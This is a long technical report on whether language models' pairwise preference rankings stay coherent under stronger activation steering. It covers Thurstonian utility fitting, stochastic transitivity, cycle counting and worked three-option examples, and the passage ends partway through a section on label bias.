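# Coherence of language model preferences under increasing steering strength

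## How preferences are measured and how steering works

When a large language model chooses between two options across many pairs, its choices often fit a ranking fairly well. Activation steering changes these choices without retraining the model. An experimenter multiplies a fixed vector by a number, the steering strength, and adds the result to the model's internal activations as it runs. The open question is what happens to the ranking as the steering strength increases.

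A model might prefer a horse to a kayak, a kayak to ten dollars, and a horse to ten dollars. Steering may reverse all three preferences, which would still form a ranking. But it may reverse only the last, so that the model prefers ten dollars to a horse, and then no ranking fits. Steering may also make the model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, or make it answer "A" whatever the options are. The direct test would repeat a full set of comparisons at several steering strengths, fit a utility function at each, and count the contradictions. No known study does all of this with activation steering, so the evidence comes from related experiments and from the mathematics of the models that researchers fit to choices.

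### Asking for a choice

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices, prompts that show the model two options and require it to pick one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two at a time, as option A and option B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. The options can also be tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) presented two at once and had the model choose which to complete.

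A single answer is weak evidence of a preference because a model samples its words, so the same prompt can yield "A" one time and "B" the next. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked most prompts ten times. They also asked each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders, which meant choosing a different option each time. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000.

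Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering "A" in both orders as an expression of indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and utility models fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out choices markedly better. This interpretation is plausible when the model is nearly indifferent between the two options. It is less safe under steering, because a vector might make the model favour the letter A itself, which would produce the same averaged figures.

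The number of questions grows quickly, because n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, for a total of 102,960 queries. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* would make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. They fitted a first model to a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. A steering study has to repeat the measurement at every strength. It cannot safely reuse the pairs that were informative at strength zero, because the steering vector may change which options have similar utilities.

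### From choices to utilities

The model that these studies fit goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. A Thurstonian model treats the value of each option as a normal distribution, with a mean μ, which is the option's utility, and a variance σ². Each asking amounts to one draw from each distribution, and the option with the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The chance that x wins is then

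P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the point t.

Suppose the horse has utility 1.0 and the kayak 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model picks the horse with probability Φ(0.6), or 0.73. Doubling both standard deviations lowers the probability to Φ(0.3), or 0.62, even though the utilities stay the same.

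Researchers estimate the μ's and σ's by maximum likelihood. If the model chose x over y in k of n trials, that pair contributes k log P + (n − k) log(1 − P) to a total, and a computer finds the parameters that maximize the total over all pairs. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example in which students in Vienna compared six universities, in pairs, as places for a semester abroad. The estimated μ was 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris. With the variance of the difference fixed at one, the predicted share for London is Φ(0.421), or 0.66. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided evenly gives London 199 of 303, which is also 0.66. This agreement is not guaranteed, because five free parameters have to fit all 15 pairs.

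For language models, fit is usually measured by held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons left out of the fitting in which the option with the higher fitted utility won. Each comparison is reduced to its winner, so a pair split 95 to 5 counts the same as a pair split 55 to 45. Likelihood also takes these proportions into account. If steering made choices noisier without changing any winner, accuracy could stay the same.

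Strong steering can also make the fitting procedure fail. If an option wins every comparison, its utility has no finite best estimate, because raising the utility always improves the likelihood. Cattelan describes this problem for players who win all their matches in a tournament; the remedies add a penalty that keeps the estimate finite. A steering vector that made the model always choose one option would cause the same problem, and with a penalty added, the size of that option's utility would depend more on the penalty than on the model's choices.

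Only differences between utilities enter the formula, so adding 5 to every μ changes no probability. As Cattelan points out, two people can give identical answers although one likes all the items and the other dislikes all of them. Analysts fix the zero point by convention, setting one option's utility to zero or making all the utilities sum to zero. A steering vector that raised every option's utility by the same amount would therefore be undetectable in pairwise data, however large the increase. Detecting it would require other choice experiments or further assumptions about where zero lies. Gilg and colleagues avoid the problem in their main steering test by adding the vector over the words of one task and subtracting it over the words of the other, which acts directly on the difference.

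The scale is also arbitrary, because multiplying every μ and every σ by the same positive number leaves the fraction inside Φ unchanged. Gilg and colleagues therefore standardise each set of utilities before they compare average preferences across personas, the characters that a prompt can make a model adopt. Doubling every σ has the same effect on choices as halving every gap between utilities, so if choices drift towards 50–50 as steering strength rises, nobody can tell from the choices alone whether the options have become closer in value or the chooser more erratic.

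### Cycles and stochastic transitivity

A cycle is a set of three choices, such as x over y, y over z, and z over x, that is inconsistent with any ranking. Mazeika and colleagues estimate how common cycles are by drawing triples of options at random, and *How AI Systems Think About Education* uses the same procedure. For comparison, choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic.

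When repeated choices between the same options vary, transitivity is defined by how often each option is chosen. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that x beat z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that x beat z at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's at a rate of 0.84, M&M's over fruit snacks at 0.58, and KitKat over fruit snacks at 0.61. These rates satisfy weak but not strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the last rate to be at least 0.84.

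A Thurstonian model with equal variances satisfies both the weak and the strong condition. Mazeika and colleagues fit a version that gives each option its own variance, which guarantees only the weak condition. For example, let x and y have mean utilities of 1.0 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.1, and let z have a mean utility of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Then x beats y at a rate of 0.92 and y beats z at 0.56, but x beats z at only 0.60. Preferences that follow a utility function can therefore violate the strong condition, but their true rates cannot violate the weak one under this model, because the option with the higher mean utility μ wins each pair more than half the time.

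Observed violations of transitivity need careful interpretation, because pooling answers from people with different preferences can produce them even when each person is consistent. Si gives the example of three equal groups who rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Two thirds of people prefer x to y and two thirds prefer y to z, but only one third prefer x to z, so the pooled preferences form a cycle. In the two human experiments that Si re-analysed, differences between people alone explained the violations well. The same could happen in a single steered model if a vector of moderate strength brought out different personas in different samples, each with a consistent ranking.

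Chance can also produce cycles. If a pair is asked ten times, an option with a true win rate of 0.6 loses the majority about one time in six, so cycles will appear among near-ties even when the underlying rates are transitive. Failing to find violations also doesn't prove that there are none. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by making intransitivity the null hypothesis, which the data must reject. This is a demanding standard. For three options asked ten times per pair, with eight of ten answers in the expected direction for every pair, Toyoda's formula gives a score of 3.85, below the 4.23 needed at the 5% level. That threshold is exact only for large samples, so it is a rough guide at ten askings. Toyoda's own simulations use between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair. Ten askings per pair can be enough to fit utilities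 over hundreds of options, where each option appears in many pairs, but still too few to verify that any one triple is transitive.

Fixed-answer bias can also make preferences look coherent. If a model always answers "A", averaging over the two presentation orders gives every option a win rate of exactly one half against every other option. Both forms of stochastic transitivity then hold, and there are no strict cycles. A low cycle count under strong steering is therefore weak evidence of coherence without a check for this bias.

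### Steering vectors and the size of a push

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each of them. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it, so a vector inserted at one layer travels on through the layers above. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, "A" and "B" among them. Steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

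h + m·v

where v is the steering vector and m the steering strength. Experimenters also choose where in the text to apply it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, steer every token of the prompt in their main experiments, while the method in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) changes only the last one.

One common way to obtain v is to take a difference of means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues collect 500 responses that display a concept, such as joy, and 500 that either express its opposite or come from an empty prompt. They average the activations within each set and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting vector contains every systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones.

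A steering vector can also be derived from the preferences themselves. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to a model's choices among thousands of tasks, then trained a linear probe, w·h + b, to predict each task's utility from the model's activations h. They used the weights w as the steering vector. Adding m·w to an activation raises the probe's prediction by m times the squared length of w, but later layers may not use that direction when the model chooses. Steering with w strongly shifted the choices of Google's Gemma-3-27B. In a ten-pair pilot on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities slightly better than on Gemma, but the effect of steering was roughly 15 times smaller.

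The multiplier m means little by itself, because doubling the vector's length and halving m gives the same intervention, and because the typical size of activations differs between models and layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report results at a strength of 200, measured as a multiple of a raw difference of means. Gilg and colleagues show no results above 0.06, but they measure strength as a fraction of the mean norm, or average length, of the residual stream at the steered layer, so the two figures are not on the same scale. At 0.06, the added vector is 6% as long as a typical activation and can tilt it by at most about three and a half degrees.

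*Sensitivity or Criterion?* also scales strength by the mean norm, but first divides the norm by √d, where d is the stream's width. For a direction of length one, a strength in this unit equals the plain fraction times √d. Gemma's stream is 5,376 numbers wide, so 0.06 as a plain fraction would be about 4.4 in this unit. This conversion makes the sizes of two pushes comparable, but their effects can still differ, as they did between Gemma and the Qwen pilot, where Gilg and colleagues used the same unit. The layer, the choice of tokens and the direction also matter, so a strength that is mild in one experiment may be severe in another.

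### Coherent preferences and valid text

Researchers often check for damage from steering by seeing whether the output still reads well. This tests output validity, meaning whether the text is readable, relevant and in the requested format. Preference coherence is a different property, the degree to which choices fit one ranking or utility function. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "utility" for what this report calls output validity. In the paper's example, the model is asked for a short restaurant review. A glowing review and a scathing one are equally valid, but a string of broken words and an offer of a Python script are both invalid. In the Thurstonian sense, a utility is a number assigned to an option and does not measure how well the model writes.

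Valid replies and consistent preferences can each occur without the other. A model may answer every forced choice with one clear letter and still prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Another may garble one reply in ten but rank the options consistently in the rest. Validity is an especially weak guide to consistency in forced choice, because a badly disturbed model may still be able to produce the single letter required. Gilg and colleagues had a second language model judge whether steered responses were coherent as text, and used its judgments to help decide which steering strengths to display. Passing that test is evidence that the output is readable, but the test does not check whether the model ranks options consistently.

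Invalid answers can also distort measured coherence, because refusals and garbled replies contain no choice and are usually excluded from the data. Gilg and colleagues, for example, report how often the model chose the steered task among the trials in which it responded. If invalid replies become more common as steering strength rises, and occur mostly on hard comparisons, the remaining choices will look more orderly than the model's behaviour as a whole. A fit at any given strength is therefore hard to interpret without the share of replies that were invalid.

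## How coherent language model choices are before any steering

Language models make somewhat inconsistent choices even without a steering vector, so the number of preference cycles in a steered model means little unless it is compared with the number in the same model unsteered. This baseline depends on the model, the options and the test.

### Cycles and fit in the 2025 measurements

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published the measurements that later studies build on. They tested 23 models on their 500 outcomes. Eighteen of the models were open and five were proprietary, and they ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers compared the models by their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

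Models with higher MMLU scores chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with 25% if choices were random. The held-out accuracy of the fitted Thurstonian model also rose with scale, so a single set of utilities described the larger models' choices better.

The 1% figure depends on which triples could enter the sample. Mazeika and colleagues asked more often about pairs with similar utilities, where cycles are most likely, so triples made only of such pairs would overstate the rate across all 500 outcomes. Their fitting procedure can also fill in unasked pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions. Triples that included those predictions would understate the rate, because the predictions come from a ranking, which has no cycles.

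The utilities were stable under superficial changes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they correlated strongly across seven languages, altered punctuation and spelling, and different option labels. They also changed little when the question followed a long software-engineering log. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, left the mean utilities almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. So if a steering vector shifts utilities much more than rewording does, its effect is unlikely to be just that of a superficial change to the prompt.

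### Measuring cyclicity

A cycle rate depends on the options as well as the model. Cycles are less likely among a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact than among three gifts of similar value. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, work out this effect for the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the difference between their utilities. This model is closely related to the Thurstonian model with equal variances.

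If n options sit at equal steps along a scale and the model chooses once per pair, a triple can form a cycle in two ways: the lowest option beats the highest while the higher option wins the other two comparisons, or the lower option wins both of the closer comparisons while the highest still beats the lowest. Three neighbouring options spaced one log-odds unit apart form a cycle 13% of the time. At a spacing of five units, three options form a cycle about once in 11,000 trials. As the scale gets longer, the number of close triples grows in proportion to n but the number of all triples grows as n³, so the cycle rate falls as 1/n².

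Pokharel and colleagues did not see this decline in real data. They had three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters judge which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority. Random subsets of different sizes, drawn from pools of 325 to 698 cases, had roughly the same cycle rate, and they conclude that the models' errors do not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. This conclusion is too strong, because every triple in a pool is equally likely to land in a random subset, so the expected rate is the same at every subset size, whatever process produced the choices. Their formula assumes that the scale gets longer as options are added, but a larger sample from a fixed pool only adds options within the same range. Cycle rates at different steering strengths are therefore comparable only if the options stay the same.

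Nobody needs to inspect every triple to count the cycles. A triple that can be ranked has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option with s wins fills that role in s(s − 1)/2 triples. With one result for every pair, the number of cycles is therefore

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

where the sum runs over all options. The coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940, compares T with the largest number of cycles possible for n options:

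ζ = 1 − T/Tmax

ζ equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. For large n it is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are cyclic. Choosing by coin toss gives a ζ near 0, and an r of 1% gives about 0.96.

Suppose a model's choices among five options follow a ranking, except that it picks the lowest option over the highest. The options then have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, which gives three cycles out of a possible five and a ζ of 0.4. If the model instead reversed only two neighbouring options, there would be no cycles, because swapping them gives another valid ranking. A single reversal therefore raises the cycle count much more when the two options are far apart in the ranking than when they are close.

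It also ignores how strongly the model prefers one option to another. The Hodge decomposition, which Pokharel and colleagues describe but do not use, takes the size of each preference, or margin, into account. It splits the margins into three parts. The gradient part can be produced by giving each option a score and taking the differences. The curl part circulates around triples of options, and the harmonic part circulates only around longer loops. The harmonic part is zero if every pair has been compared, so it matters mainly in studies that ask about a subset of pairs.

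For example, log-odds of 2 for x over y, 2 for y over z, and 1 for x over z correspond to choice rates of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.73. The margins from x to y to z and back to x add up to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, whereas utilities under the Bradley–Terry model would make them add up to zero. Removing one unit of circulation from each pair leaves margins of 1, 1 and 2, which fit utilities of 1, 0 and −1. The squared margins total 9, of which the curl accounts for 3. There is no cycle, so ζ is 1, but the choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, and the curl reflects this. Tracking the curl in a steering experiment could therefore reveal a distortion before any majority choice reversed.

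Neither measure tests whether a model gives the same ranking twice. A chooser that drew a random ranking before each run and then followed it would produce no cycles, but its rankings would be unrelated from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder mismatch between consistency within a run and agreement across runs. Llama-3-8B had the highest average ζ on all four of their datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings across runs on all four, even though it had the lowest ζ on three. Agreement between runs also rises with the number of comparisons, even if the quality of each comparison stays the same, so every steering strength needs the same number of comparisons.

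### Violations of strong stochastic transitivity

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the strong condition on seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of items within four sets of 50: jokes, by how funny they are; people in the Moral Machine dilemmas, by whom a runaway car should kill; US cities, by population; and radioactive isotopes, by half-life. The prompts used four wordings and both presentation orders, with randomly drawn letters as option labels.

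For each triple they computed the shortfall, the amount by which the rate for x over z falls below the larger of the other two rates. In the snack experiment that Si cites, the shortfall is 0.84 − 0.61, or 0.23. Sampling error alone creates some shortfall, so they estimated how much to expect if the choices came from a single noisy ranking. They scored each item by its average win rate against all the others and fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' scores into a choice probability. They required only that the curve never fall and that it pass through one half at a gap of zero. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 datasets, each with as many comparisons as the real one, and compared the average shortfall in the simulated data with the average in the real data.

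The models' shortfalls exceeded the simulated ones. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each combination of wording and order to check whether pooling different prompts had caused this, and the excess remained significant in every one. The median excess was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but 0.092, or about nine percentage points per triple, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller version of the Gemma-3-27B that Gilg and colleagues steered, it ranged from 0.024 on cities to 0.086 on moral dilemmas. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, it was between 0.011 and 0.033.

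An excess as small as 0.0002 can be statistically significant but too small to matter. The simulated baseline is also approximate, because it uses average win rates in place of utilities, which works well only when the utilities are fairly close together. The larger excesses are harder to attribute to either problem. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

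Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings. Their model first draws a ranking k with probability π(k), then chooses x over y with probability

α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(θx − θy)))

where the θ's are the utilities under ranking k and α(k) is the chance that the model simply tosses a coin. They allowed up to five rankings and measured how many carried substantial weight. The moral dilemmas needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B, which in turn needed about three for the jokes.

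Chawla and colleagues then held out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture predicted the missing choice rates as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. This supports the mixture as a description of the choices but does not establish that separate rankings exist inside the model. They acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar data.

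### Why a Thurstonian model can still fit

These results are compatible with the good fits that Mazeika and colleagues report. Chawla and colleagues reject single-ranking models that give every option the same noise distribution. The model in *Utility Engineering* lets the variance differ between options, which allows violations of the strong condition.

An extreme case shows how far apart the two conditions can be. Let x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −0.1, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then

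P(x over y) = Φ(1 / √0.02) ≈ 1.00

P(y over z) = Φ(0.1 / √100.01) ≈ 0.50

P(x over z) = Φ(1.1 / √100.01) ≈ 0.54

The exact probability that y beats z is slightly above one half, so the strong condition requires x to beat z almost every time. But x wins only 54% of the time, a shortfall of 0.46. The weak condition holds, there is no cycle, and the Thurstonian model describes the choices exactly. Held-out accuracy would also look normal, because the option with the higher mean wins more often in all three pairs.

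A mixture of rankings could also make option z look erratic. If a model followed the ranking x-y-z half the time and z-x-y the other half, x would always beat y, and both would beat z half the time. These rates are close to those in the example. Chawla and colleagues found a real case of this in DeepSeek-R1 14B's judgments of city size. Denver, the 19th-largest US city, came third in two of the fitted rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the ranking with the most weight. A large variance for Denver alone might explain much of this pattern. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with Bradley–Terry models, so it is unclear whether the mixture also predicts better than a Thurstonian model with unequal variances.

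A mixture can produce a true cycle when several options change places together, as in Si's example of three equal groups with different rankings. Independent normal draws cannot, whatever their variances, so cycles that persist after many repetitions are stronger evidence against a Thurstonian model than violations of the strong condition are.

### Rankings of moral principles

A stricter test fails a complete set of choices if even one triple is inconsistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied this test to seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each model read pairs of one-sentence scenarios, each describing a violation of one principle, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats, and chose which of the two was morally worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs and 35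 triples. The study used six sets of scenarios, graded by severity, and presented each in two orders, which gave 12 choice sets for each of five models, or 60 in all.

Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of sampling repeated answers. This removes sampling error but restricts the test to answers given without prior reasoning. At a threshold of 0.5, a set passes if a single ranking agrees with the more probable answer in every pair, which amounts to weak stochastic transitivity. At a threshold of 0.9, the answer that agrees with the ranking must also have a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair.

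Of the 60 sets, 36 passed at one half and only eight at 0.9. GPT-5.2 did best, passing ten of its 12 sets at one half and six at 0.9. DeepSeek V3.2 passed nine at one half but none at 0.9, so its choices usually followed a ranking, but only weakly. Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast together passed 17 of their 36 sets at one half. At 0.9, Llama and Grok each passed one set and Gemini passed none.

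A pass rate of 60% and cycle rates below 1% measure different things, because a set passes only if none of its 35 triples is cyclic. If each triple independently had a 1.5% chance of being cyclic, about 59% of sets would pass. Cycles tend to occur together, because one reversed pair can create several, so the true cycle rate is probably higher than 1.5%. The choices are still far from random, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of 21 choices fit a ranking. The principles are also close competitors, unlike many of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*.

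Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of rankings could produce each set of probabilities. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and a computer searched for weights on these rankings that would reproduce all 21 probabilities. One necessary condition is that

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for every triple, since any ranking that places x above y and y above z also places x above z. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed: five each from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and three from Grok.

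A Thurstonian model is a mixture of rankings, even if its variances are unequal, because each set of draws from the options' distributions puts the options in some order. So no Thurstonian model can exactly reproduce the 47 sets that failed. One might still come close, because the test counts even very small violations as failures. Probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.99 break the condition by 0.008, although they describe a language model that follows one ranking nearly all the time.

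Averaging hid most of these failures. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the one-half test and the mixture test. Their rankings were similar, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averaged choices even though none of its individual sets did. Llama 4 was the exception. In its averaged data, 11 of the 35 triples formed cycles, more than the quarter expected from coin tosses.

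Averaging removes the effect of option order, among other things. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. Averaged choices describe a model's overall tendencies, while a user sees the answer to one prompt. A steering study that reported only averages could therefore miss a loss of consistency within each prompt format, or mistake an existing inconsistency for an effect of the steering vector.

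### Whether utilities act as incentives

A utility function that closely fits a model's answers to one kind of question may still reveal little about its answers to other kinds. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities partly predicted open-ended choices. They asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, without listing the options, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

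Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models over four kinds of outcome. Three were lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was political policies. The preferences were coherent by the usual standards. Held-out accuracy in the 28 fits ranged from 0.889 to 1.000, with a mean of 0.944, and the choices also passed checks for transitivity.

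Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. The models were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promise of funding. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and letting the models reason before writing the essays did not raise the win rate.

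The judges could detect differences in effort. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, the text won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was significant in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. When the prompt promised to fund something harmful, the win rate against a prompt with no sponsor fell to 40.5%, so the models did not simply ignore the stated consequences. The effect was missing only for the models' own rankings.

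Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate behaviour. Their experiment supports this for writing tasks with promised outcomes, though a fictional sponsor's promises may be a weak incentive. It doesn't show whether utilities guide a model's behaviour when the model can bring about an outcome directly, as when Gilg and colleagues let a model choose which task to complete. A steering vector could also reorder a model's forced choices into a new, coherent ranking without changing how much effort the model puts into obtaining the options it now ranks higher.

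## What a stronger push can do to a ranking: a worked example with three options

Steering could change a ranking in at least five ways. It could raise the utility of one option, make every choice noisier, favour one answer label, make the model choose the same option every time, or make an option more likely to be chosen over some alternatives but not others. An invented example with three options shows how each change would affect cycles and fit. Its numbers are calculated, not measured from a model.

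### The starting point

Let options x, y and z have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of one half. The difference between any two has a variance of 1, so the Thurstonian formula reduces to P = Φ(difference in utility). The model picks x over y with probability Φ(1), or 0.841, and y over z with the same probability. It picks x over z with probability Φ(2), or 0.977.

If the model answers each of the three comparisons once, a cycle can run in either of two directions. Its total probability is

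P(x over y) · P(y over z) · P(z over x) + P(y over x) · P(z over y) · P(x over z)

which here equals 0.841 × 0.841 × 0.023 + 0.159 × 0.159 × 0.977, or 4.1%. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, sum the same two products over every triple to count the cycles in a full set of comparisons. Multiplying out gives a shorter form,

P(cycle) = 1/4 + e₁e₂ + e₂e₃ + e₃e₁

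where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the amounts by which P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(z over x) exceed one half. In the example they are 0.341, 0.341 and −0.477. Coin tossing makes all three zero, which leaves 25%.

The formula assumes that the three answers are independent, so each question needs a fresh conversation. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) had twelve open models choose between gambles under 30 combinations of gamble set and question format. The average model satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 22.7 of the 30 combinations when each question stood alone, but in only 11.1 when the prompt also listed the model's last ten choices. Leaving earlier answers in the context of a steering experiment could therefore cause inconsistencies unrelated to the vector.

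### An orderly shift in one option

Suppose steering adds g to the utility of z and changes nothing else. As g grows, z rises in the ranking, first past y and then past x. How g depends on the steering strength is a separate question.

| Gain g | Utilities of x, y, z | Ranking | Cycles in single choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | x, y, z | 4.1% |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | x, then y and z tied | 13.3% |
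| 1.5 | 2, 1, 1.5 | x, z, y | 15.6% |
| 2 | 2, 1, 2 | x and z tied, then y | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | z, x, y | 4.1% |
| 4 | 2, 1, 4 | z, x, y | 0.5% |

Cycles nearly quadruple and then almost vanish, although at every value of g a single set of utilities describes the choices exactly. Cycles increase at first because z comes close to both other options, so more individual answers go against the ranking. An experimenter who tested only the strengths corresponding to g = 0 and g = 1.5 might conclude that steering was damaging the model's preferences, even though a stronger push would have brought the cycle rate below its starting value.

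Asking the model each comparison 11 times and taking the majority answer removes most of the rise in the cycle rate. At g = 1.5, the rate drops from 15.6% to 1.1%.

A vector that moved a single option through a large set would barely change the overall cycle rate, because each option belongs to only 3/n of all triples, or 0.6% when n is 500. The rise may be too small to notice unless the count focuses on triples that contain the steered option. A vector that moved a whole category of options past another category would have a larger effect.

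### Noisier choices

Noise makes the answers less reliable without changing the order of the utilities. Doubling every standard deviation has the same effect on choices as halving every utility, to 1, 0.5 and 0. The model then picks x over y and y over z with probability 0.691 each, and x over z with probability 0.841. The cycle rate rises to 15.6%, the same as in the orderly shift at g = 1.5, because adjacent options are half a unit apart in both cases. Dividing the original utilities by four raises the cycle rate to 22.2%, and the rate approaches 25% as the noise grows further.

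Chawla and colleagues' model of choice includes another kind of noise, occasional coin tosses. If the language model tosses a coin with probability α and otherwise follows its utilities, each e in the short formula is multiplied by 1 − α, and the gap between the cycle rate and 25% is multiplied by (1 − α)². With α at one third, the cycle rate reaches 15.7%, almost the same as when the utilities are halved.

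The choice rates differ slightly, however. The coin tosses give 0.728 for the two neighbouring pairs and 0.818 for x over z. With only three options, a Thurstonian model can match these rates exactly if y has about an eighth of the variance of the others, so we can't tell from the fit which kind of noise is present. Comparisons between very unequal options would help distinguish them. Under coin tossing with α at one third, no option can win more than five sixths of the time, however much better it is. If the noise only stretches the scale, a large enough gap in utility still produces near-certain choices.

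Sampling temperature is a real example of noise that an experimenter can turn up. A temperature of T divides the log-odds between the two answers by T, so raising it moves every probability towards one half but never across it. The average over two presentation orders also stays on the same side of one half. Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which side of one half each rate falls, so temperature cannot affect it. Song and colleagues found that it stayed stable in 20 models at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Over the same range, the average number of conditions in which a mixture of rankings could explain the choices rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. They attribute the improvement to probabilities moving towards one half, a value that always satisfies the mixture test. Steering that only added noise could raise a coherence score in the same way.

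Studies of people have also had to separate noise from intransitivity. In one experiment, 30 people chose between five lotteries in pairs, answering each of the ten pairs 20 times, and a numerical index classified 18 of them as intransitive. *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) re-analysed the data with explicit models of variable choice. For those 18, the evidence favoured a model that permits intransitivity in six cases and a transitive model in three, and was inconclusive in nine. The choices of one person with an index of 0.42 fitted a mixture of transitive rankings well, while those of another with an index of 0.30 fitted neither of the transitive models.

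Choices can be erratic and still transitive, as *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports. That study also applied the mixture test to 15 choices for each of ten pairs. A steered model that became noisier without losing its ranking would resemble the patients in that study.

### A bias towards one label

Steering might instead favour the answer "A". Let the bias add b to the difference inside Φ when an option carries that label, and subtract b when its rival does. If an option leads its rival by d, its win rate averaged over the two presentation orders is

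½ [Φ(d + b) + Φ(d − b)]

With d = 1 and b = 3, this is the average of 0.99997 and 0.02275, or 0.511. For x over z, where d = 2, the average is 0.579. The higher-ranked option still wins a majority in all three pairs, but two of the pairs are very close to a tie.

The cycle rate now depends on how the experimenter orders the options in each question. If the order is random for each question, the rate is 24.8%, almost the same as for coin tossing. If x always appears first, and y appears before z, the model nearly always picks the first option and produces a ranking with no cycles. If x appears before y, y before z, and z before x, the same bias produces a cycle 84% of the time.

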